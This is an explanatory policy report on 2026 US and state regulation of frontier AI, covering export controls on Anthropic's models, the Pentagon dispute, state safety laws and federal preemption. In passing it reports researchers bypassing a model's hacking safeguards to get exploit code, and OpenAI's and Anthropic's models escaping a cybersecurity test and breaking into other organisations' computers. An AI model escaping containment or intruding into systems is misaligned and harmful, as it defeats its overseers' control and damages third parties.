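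Some companies may consent because they fear what officials would do if they refused. After the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic, a developer could reasonably expect the government to act against it if it released a model with strong hacking skills without showing it to officials first. This fear makes the reviews more effective for now, but it depends on this administration's willingness to use its other powers. If a later president ruled out using those powers, companies would be freer to refuse.

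The unit is also moving closer to the president. In October The Information, a technology news site, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could mute findings to suit the industry, while others hoped the unit would gain influence and money. Both could happen. A testing unit inside the White House can get a company's attention quickly, but it is also easier for the next president to redirect than a team of civil servants in a standards body.

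Obernolte's bill would give CAISI a permanent basis in statute. It would also authorize funding, though Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law. That legal basis would not by itself oblige any company to hand over a model. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

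## Federal pressure through export controls, contracts and investigations

The federal government can also pressure companies through means other than promises and testing agreements. In the first half of 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market and pressed OpenAI to limit the release of one of its own models. It also barred Anthropic from military work after the company refused to lift its limits on how the armed forces could use its models.

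### What counts as informal coercion

Informal coercion is when the government tries to change a company's conduct without publishing a rule, by using a power granted for another purpose or the prospect of using it. "Informal" refers only to the lack of a published rule. An order given this way may still be legally binding, and ignoring it may be a crime.

Informal coercion differs from a voluntary commitment in what happens to a company that refuses. Declining to sign the Accord risked little more than bad publicity, while ignoring an export control order can lead to prosecution. A White House request is harder to classify if the same officials have just punished a competitor, because the company has to guess how they would respond to a refusal.

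### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

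On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has often sent such letters about chips for particular Chinese buyers. Lutnick's letter was much broader, covering access by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm Spencer Fane writes that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationalities in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

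Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of the letter, adds that he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Both uses were new. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in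 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a customer use software remotely, without handing over the technology, was not an export. People use Fable 5 in this way, sending it requests over the internet without receiving a copy of the model.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and found that each could produce the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking for an end to the restrictions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's claim that Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Anthropic has an interest in the results of its tests, but the government has not published any evidence that rebuts them.

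On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, which he could change at any time. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Frenkel and Swanson report that Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

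Like the Accord's, these promises are vaguely worded, but Anthropic made them while its main new product was off the market, and Lutnick can restore the controls if the company breaks them. They also cover future models, which had nothing to do with the reported flaw. The episode was therefore more than an ordinary export decision, even if the fear of foreign misuse was sincere.

The pressure led Anthropic to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Whether this made users safer depends on how dangerous the technique was. If eight other models could do the same work, a hacker could use one of those instead.

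### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government approached OpenAI within two weeks. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

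OpenAI complied the next day. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which suggests that it only informed officials. But Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the roughly 20 companies in the preview. Hiru News, citing a memo by Sam Altman, also describes the government as approving access "customer by customer".

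OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the general public on 9 July, after 13 days and further tests by CAISI. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

The official was right about the law, since the June 2026 order rules out mandatory licensing. But the controls on Anthropic's models were still in force when OpenAI received the request, so OpenAI had good reason to fear a similar letter if it refused. OpenAI also said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default", so it probably would not have chosen the arrangement on its own.

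The effect on safety is hard to measure. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but did not describe them (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had concluded that the model did not cross the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in its Preparedness Framework, so the government asked for more caution than that threshold required. However, OpenAI was planning more tests by human experts during the preview, so some of the 13 days might have gone to testing anyway.

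### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

Months before officials worried that Anthropic's models were too easy to misuse, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, complained that they were too restricted. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. In later talks, the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

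Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to agree, and it did not. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) quotes the social media posts that followed. Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial activity with Anthropic, and Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

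In letters dated 3 March, the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) calls this the first such designation of an American company. The designation allows the department to remove Claude from its systems and to stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, although Hegseth's post had implied that it would.

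The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts:

- In San Francisco, Anthropic challenged the designation under a defence procurement law. Judge Rita Lin suspended it on 26 March and ruled in August that it was unlawful. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing it.
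- In Washington, Anthropic challenged the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The federal appeals court there, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend it and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one.

These rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested because they interpret different laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court did not dispute Lin's finding that the procurement law requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none, but held that the 2018 act has no such requirement. The court's concern, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The department's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions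 at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that the model might fail during an operation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Most safeguards make a model refuse something, so if the majority's reading stands, the department may be able to exclude a supplier because of a refusal built in for safety, provided it can show a reasonable security concern.

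On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse thought it likely to take the case because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, Anthropic is still excluded from Defense Department work, but other federal agencies can use Claude.

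### Pressure for and against safeguards

The same administration pressed for tighter release of some models and looser limits on the use of others.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Military use of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials wanted | Stronger protection against misuse | A small first group of users and more tests | Use for all lawful purposes |
| Power used | Export controls | None; a request from the White House | Supply chain security and procurement law |
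| Cost of refusing | Criminal and civil penalties | Not stated | Exclusion from Defense Department work |
| How long it lasted | 18 days | 13 days | In force since March 2026 |
| The company's response | Added a safeguard and made promises | Limited the release and made undisclosed changes | Kept its limits and sued |

This administration was very strict in some respects and very lax in others, which makes more sense if officials mainly wanted control over powerful models. They wanted to keep hacking tools from adversaries and to prevent suppliers from telling the armed forces what to do. They supported safeguards that served the first aim, but not those that interfered with the second.

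Different officials were also in charge. In early June, the Defense Department reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). Anthropic says it had by then spent weeks helping other parts of the government prepare the June order. In September, Lutnick described the company as "back on the right side" (Axios, 2026, *Lutnick*). Later that month, Hegseth celebrated the court ruling against Anthropic, and within days Trump signed the Accord with its chief executive.

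The earlier model of voluntary action can include this kind of pressure. Let r be the chance that the government punishes a company for keeping a safeguard, and S the cost of the punishment. The company then keeps the safeguard if

c + rS ≤ b + pM

The invented company from before, with c = 25, b = 20, M = 100 and p = 0.1, kept its safeguard because 25 is less than 30. If it now faces a 20% chance of a punishment that costs 50, the left side rises by 10 to 35 and the company drops the safeguard, even though the safeguard's cost and the chance of a law have not changed.

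Anthropic kept its limits on military use even after the government punished it, so it must have valued them highly, whether for principle, reputation or staff loyalty. A company with weaker reasons might have given in before the deadline, perhaps without outsiders ever hearing of it. This kind of pressure therefore probably works more often than public disputes suggest.

### Terms in federal contracts

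The government can also attach conditions to what it buys. These conditions are less coercive if officials publish them in advance and apply them to every supplier, because a company that refuses loses only the sale. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made a similar point in the Defense Department case, arguing that the government could choose not to buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs.

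The best-known condition comes from Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI", which tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The administration uses "neutral" to mean free of built-in bias towards ideas such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Arnold & Porter notes that contracts must make a supplier pay to shut down a system that breaks these principles if it isn't fixed within a reasonable time. The order leaves some room for models that express such views when a user asks.

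The order could affect safeguards against discriminatory answers, but it has little to do with preventing models from helping with hacking or bioweapons. A developer might remove an anti-discrimination safeguard to avoid an argument about whether it is ideological. It could also build a separate version for federal customers. Arnold & Porter suggests this may be necessary if other customers or countries expect the safeguard. The less it costs to maintain two versions, the less the order will affect the model everyone else uses.

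In June 2026, the General Services Administration was considering a more conventional requirement, a privacy and security clause. According to Axios, the clause would apply to language models that process government information. A company that improved its security to meet it might well use the improvements for all its customers, since running two security systems is wasteful. But the clause would not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

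Contract terms can also outlast the president who introduced them, because a new administration that wants different terms has to negotiate them or wait for the next purchase. Such terms will matter most to the AI companies that do the most federal business.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test, so the disclosure did not prompt it.

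Answering the FTC's demands for documents takes lawyers' and senior staff's time even before the agency accuses a company of anything, and emails about a rushed safety test could look bad in court. A company may therefore tighten its testing or soften its public claims about safety as soon as an investigation begins. Anthropic has a further reason to settle any problem quickly because it has filed confidentially to go public and would have to disclose serious legal risks to investors.

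An investigation into false claims about safety would be an ordinary use of the FTC's power. It would become informal coercion if officials offered to drop it in exchange for something unrelated, such as support for the administration's policies. No public evidence shows that this has happened. But the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so a company might worry that what it tells one will affect how the other treats it.

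### Arguments over case-by-case action

The best argument for acting case by case is speed. The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 three days after its release, whereas Biden's reporting rule never got past a draft. An order can also be tailored to each model's risk. When Lutnick began to lift the controls, Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5 despite having weaker safeguards, which was sensible because he knew who would be using it. A general rule based only on the model might have brought Fable 5 back first.

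Secrecy can also help because a public order that explained exactly how to get past Fable 5's safeguards would have taught hackers the method. But this justifies keeping only the method secret. Just Security argued that the department could issue public guidance on the type of threat, what a company must do to address it, and whether other models are likely to face the same treatment.

Without such guidance, companies find it hard to plan. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, wanted a formal process in place of one-off licences, and an adviser to several developers said they were "walking on eggshells" (PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026)). A developer that doesn't know which safeguards will satisfy officials may spend its money on whatever they complained about last, even if another risk is greater.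 Companies may also become less willing to report flaws in one another's models if a report can lead to a product being taken off the market within hours.

Customers also have to plan for sudden restrictions. In August, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats warned that these would push businesses towards Chinese models. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Gioino that companies chose those models mainly for their price, though he agreed that unpredictability made the problem worse. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power over American models as a "kill switch" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

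The improvisation of June may have been temporary, since a framework for testing has existed since August, but the White House has not published it, which weakens this defense of the administration. Some of Trump's allies also disliked the new approach. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, called Anthropic reckless on 13 June (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but about two weeks later he warned against any restriction on access to advanced models (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

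Favouritism is a more serious worry, because a company should not need good personal relations with a cabinet secretary to sell its product. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report critics' concern that a system without published criteria or appeals lets the government decide which companies reach the market. Anthropic was already in a public dispute with the administration when Lutnick stopped its models, and Axios reported that personality differences had made the clash worse. An Anthropic representative then helped repair the relationship in several conversations with Lutnick.

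The restriction on OpenAI is evidence against simple favouritism, because OpenAI was on better terms with the White House and still had to wait. But OpenAI received a request and could serve about 20 customers, while Anthropic received a threat of prosecution and at first could not serve any. One possible non-political explanation for the difference is that Fable 5 was already on the market and GPT-5.6 was not. Nobody can rule out a political motive unless officials show how they judged each model.

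The legal basis for the export controls was also weak. Members of Congress had proposed a bill to let the Commerce Department control remote access, which suggests they thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the June letter, and the case was still pending when Lutnick lifted the controls. Mayer Brown suggests a sounder approach, in which the department would publish technical criteria for the models that concern it and apply them to every developer. Anthropic asked for something similar in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

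An order can be hard to resist even when its legal basis is weak. Anthropic sued the Defense Department over the loss of military work, and almost nine months later the case was still unresolved. The company negotiated with the Commerce Department, and its models were back on the market in less than three weeks. A company whose newest product is off the market will usually prefer to negotiate, even if it expects to win in court, so judges may seldom rule on whether such an order was lawful. A later president could then send similar letters with the law still unsettled.

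## State and European law when federal policy changes

A president can revoke an executive order, but not a state statute or a European regulation. If California requires a developer to publish a safety framework, that requirement remains in force when the administration changes. Because the mandate already exists, p is 1 for that safeguard in the model of the background threat.

A state law can also affect what a company does in the rest of the country. A developer normally tests one model before release. If the tests show that the model can help make a nerve agent, that finding applies in Texas as well as California, so a second, weaker process for Texas would save very little. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that California, New York and Illinois have together set a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers will deploy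 their systems in those states as well as nationwide.

This effect is strongest for safeguards that apply to a whole model or company, such as tests before release, security for the model's weights and a published safety framework. It is weaker for practices a company can vary by place or customer. For example, a developer can report an incident to one state and not another, or hold a product back from Europe. A company that had been doing more than the law requires can also cut back to the legal minimum.

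### What each law requires

Three states have passed laws on frontier models, all since Trump returned to office. California's came first, in September 2025, and the other two follow it closely. The European Union's AI Act is older and much broader, but one part covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
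| California, SB 53 | Developers of general models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with the main duties on those above the same revenue threshold | Similar to California's, but with incident reports within 72 hours and a state office that can write further rules | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
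| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, with the main duties on large ones | Similar to California's, plus incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Civil penalties, with a separate maximum for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies that offer such models in the EU, with extra safety duties that normally apply above 10^25 operations | Technical documentation and a copyright policy; for the most capable models, also testing, reduction of serious risks, incident reports and cybersecurity | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

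The American state laws became more alike. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, because she thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments of March 2026 brought it closer to California's law, which makes it easier for a company to run one process for every state. They also weakened it by cutting the maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

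*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the state's law as the first to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year. California considered requiring such audits and a "kill switch" for certain models but left both out of its law, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from disclosure to verification, since the other laws rely mainly on what companies write about themselves.

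A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under its safety chapter, makers of the most capable models write a safety framework and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The public may see only a summary. Signing is voluntary. Most large American developers signed, but xAI accepted only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. Meta is still bound by the Act and has to show its compliance another way.

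The European Union can fine a company much more heavily than any of these states can. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European fine could be as high as $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million.

### How a company's own promise becomes enforceable

Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it secures unreleased weights and how it uses outside evaluators. A company that breaks its own framework violates the law.

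A company's framework might promise that an outside laboratory will check a model's protections against biological misuse before release. In 2025, the FTC might have had a deception case against a company that skipped the check, if the promise had misled customers. Since January 2026, California's Attorney General has been able to sue over the skipped check without showing that the company misled anyone. If the company also claims that the check took place, that false statement is a separate violation, unless the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

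A large developer must now also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new model, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information satisfies the law. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

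Under SB 53, a company still decides most of what its framework requires. The law does not specify how much help with a weapon is too much or which protections are good enough. A company must describe its approach to outside testing, but the law sets no minimum amount. A company that has promised testing by an outside laboratory can remove that promise from its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The public can see when the company weakened its policy and its stated reasons, but California cannot veto the change.

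Holding companies to their own safety frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. A company that writes "an outside laboratory will test every model" risks a lawsuit if it doesn't follow through, while one that writes "we may consult outside experts where appropriate" risks almost nothing. The law is therefore better at stopping companies from abandoning their frameworks than at stopping them from making the frameworks vague.

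Outsiders also need a way to learn when a company breaks its promises. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report violations to the Attorney General, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. These developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Employee reports to the Attorney General and these summaries are both exempt from public records requests.

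SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal standard for incident reports in place of the state's, but only if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. The office must withdraw that acceptance if the standard later falls short. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, New York's new office can also approve federal alternatives.

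An administration could weaken SB 53 for a major supplier without going through Congress, because the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. For example, a defence contract that forbade a company to disclose certain test results could override its duty under California law to publish them.

### Attempts to override state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can write it into a statute, or a court can find it implied if a company cannot obey both laws or if the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. Federal regulations can also preempt state law, but only under a power that Congress has granted. Without a federal law on frontier safety, these state laws are harder to preempt because there is little federal law for them to conflict with.

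The most direct attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). House Republican leaders tried again that November, but that attempt also failed. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, reports that they were considering using the annual defence bill and that Trump backed the idea the next day.

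Trump then turned to Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025. It has two main weapons against state laws:

- The Attorney General had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge them in court.
- States with "onerous" AI laws lose access to part of a federal broadband programme, namely the money for purposes other than building networks.

The order binds federal officials and puts federal funding for states at risk, but it did not suspend any state law. To block one, the task force has to persuade a judge, and with no federal safety statute to rely on, it may have to argue that the state is unlawfully regulating interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to a California law that in practice governs pig farms in other states. Companies can also argue that forced disclosure violates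 their freedom of speech, which may be a better argument against laws that require them to publish reports.

New York was not deterred. Jones Walker, a law firm, notes that Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after Trump's order.

The White House followed on 20 March 2026 with a nonbinding framework for Congress. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, it recommended barring states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", while sparing general child protection laws. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preempting state laws will take a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

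On 1 July 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on its policy statement about models that distort their answers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports the FTC's theory that federal regulation implicitly overrides state laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. Even a final policy statement would only set out the FTC's view, which a court would not have to accept. The theory also has little bearing on frontier safety laws, because the FTC is concerned with states that push a model towards inaccurate answers, while SB 53 mainly requires companies to write down how they handle catastrophic risks and follow what they wrote.

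By late November 2026, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling against a state AI law. Of these measures, only the executive order had any direct legal effect, and that effect was on federal officials and grants.

### Colorado and Utah

Federal pressure can still change state law before a court rules. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered discrimination by AI systems used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

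The suits may have hastened the change, but Colorado officials already had doubts about the original act. Polis voiced reservations when he signed it, and the legislature postponed it in August 2025, months before Trump's order. The replacement was already law by the time the FTC cited the original act as its example.

The pressure was clearer in Utah, where State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill much like SB 53, with public safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force, but it probably worked because it came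 from a president of the same party. The White House has much less influence over Democratic legislatures, and Democrats controlled all three states that passed frontier AI laws.

The letter does not seem to have hurt Fiefia with his voters. In June he defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session.

### The FRONTIER Act as a ceiling or a floor

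Only Congress can settle the matter by statute, and the result will depend on how it writes the preemption clause. The clause could set a ceiling, which bars states from demanding more than federal law does, or a floor, which sets a minimum and leaves stricter state rules in force.

Before writing the FRONTIER Act, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed preempting state laws for three years in their June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft could have displaced all three frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the preemption.

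The FRONTIER Act, which the pair introduced on 23 July, is narrower in subject, but its preemption has no time limit. Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing anything that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). States could still apply general laws, protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI systems. The word "new" could be read as sparing laws already on the books, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of the clause.

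In exchange, the bill would have created much stronger federal duties. Developers would fall into three tiers, all above 10^26 operations:

- All frontier developers would publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also follow a framework that meets federal minimum standards and pay for a yearly audit.
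- Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also hire a federally licensed verifier. It would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks.

Many violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could help enforce the act. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days.

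Trahan's new outline of 19 November replaces the ceiling with "floor preemption". The federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Lau and colleagues report, citing Politico, that the new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

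If the federal act gave companies seven days to report an incident, for example, the ceiling would replace both California's 15-day rule and Illinois' 72-hour rule with the seven-day deadline. Under the floor, Illinois could keep its stricter 72-hour rule, but the seven-day deadline would still replace California's.

The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. In California, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, whereas the FRONTIER Act would count the theft itself. A federal ceiling could therefore make the rules stricter in a state with a narrower definition, and it would cover companies in every state.

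A ceiling is dangerous mainly because it would tie safety rules more closely to the president. An official appointed by the Secretary of Commerce would write the minimum standards and license the verifiers. That official could also raise but not lower the thresholds for computing power and revenue, and raising them would exempt some companies. If a later administration used these powers to loosen the rules, states could enforce the remaining rules but could not add to them, as they could under a floor.

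A federal floor is hard to apply because someone has to decide whether state or federal law is more protective. Illinois requires a yearly audit of whether a company follows its framework, while a federal verifier would judge whether the framework is good enough. A company might argue that the federal check is stricter and makes Illinois' audit redundant. A floor also gives up much of the uniformity that industry wants. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, called for one harmonized national approach (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

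The bill would limit presidents as well as states. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have to give written reasons and notify Congress, and the developer could get a hearing. The Commerce Department offered none of this when it stopped Anthropic's models in June. But the department's letter relied on the risk of foreign military use, so a future Commerce Secretary might try to avoid the procedure by citing the same risk.

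### How much state law protects against a change in Washington

The administration still matters despite these laws, in part because their requirements begin partway through Trump's term. When he revoked Biden's order in January 2025, no state frontier law existed and the European duties were more than six months away. California's law took effect almost a year into his term, and Illinois' audits will begin about a year before it ends. State law can therefore explain why companies kept a safeguard in early 2025 only if they expected such laws to come.

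SB 53 also largely required what the leading companies were already doing. According to its opening findings, the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice. For those companies, the law mainly makes it harder to abandon those practices.

California's thresholds also leave a gap, because a start-up that spends billions on training but has little revenue would be exempt from the framework requirement. It would still have to publish a basic report with a new model and disclose critical incidents. The FRONTIER Act's spending test would cover many more such companies. SB 53 also applies only to general models, so, like the federal testing framework, it could miss a specialised model trained on DNA sequences.

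A covered company may not have to report even a serious failure. When OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test in 2026, nobody was reported hurt, so SB 53's clause on loss of control would probably not have applied. Its clause on models that deceive their developers might have applied, depending on what the models did and what the test was meant to provoke.

Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's civil penalties, so customers and campaign groups cannot sue for them if he declines to. The public will also learn little from the incident reports, because the summaries that the Office of Emergency Services is to publish from January 2027 will leave out the companies' names. A $1 million fine alone will not deter a large developer, though a public lawsuit over a broken safety promise could do far more damage to its reputation.

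SB 53 also does not let California stop a release. In June 2026, the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market within hours. Under SB 53, the state could only have asked whether the company had followed its own framework. State law can keep published policies and reports fairly steady, but the administration has far more influence over when a powerful model comes out and who may use it.

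More states may soon join the three. Lau and colleagues expect states may move faster than Congress. They report that Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and won full control of six more states.

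## What companies changed after the 2025 change of administration

Between February 2025 and February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each withdrew or softened a published promise about AI safety. The timing makes the change of president an obvious possible explanation, although the same companies also added safeguards during those months. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training after their own models broke into other organisations' computers.

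### The claim and the evidence it needs

The claim that Trump's return weakened AI safety combines three premises, each of which needs its own evidence:

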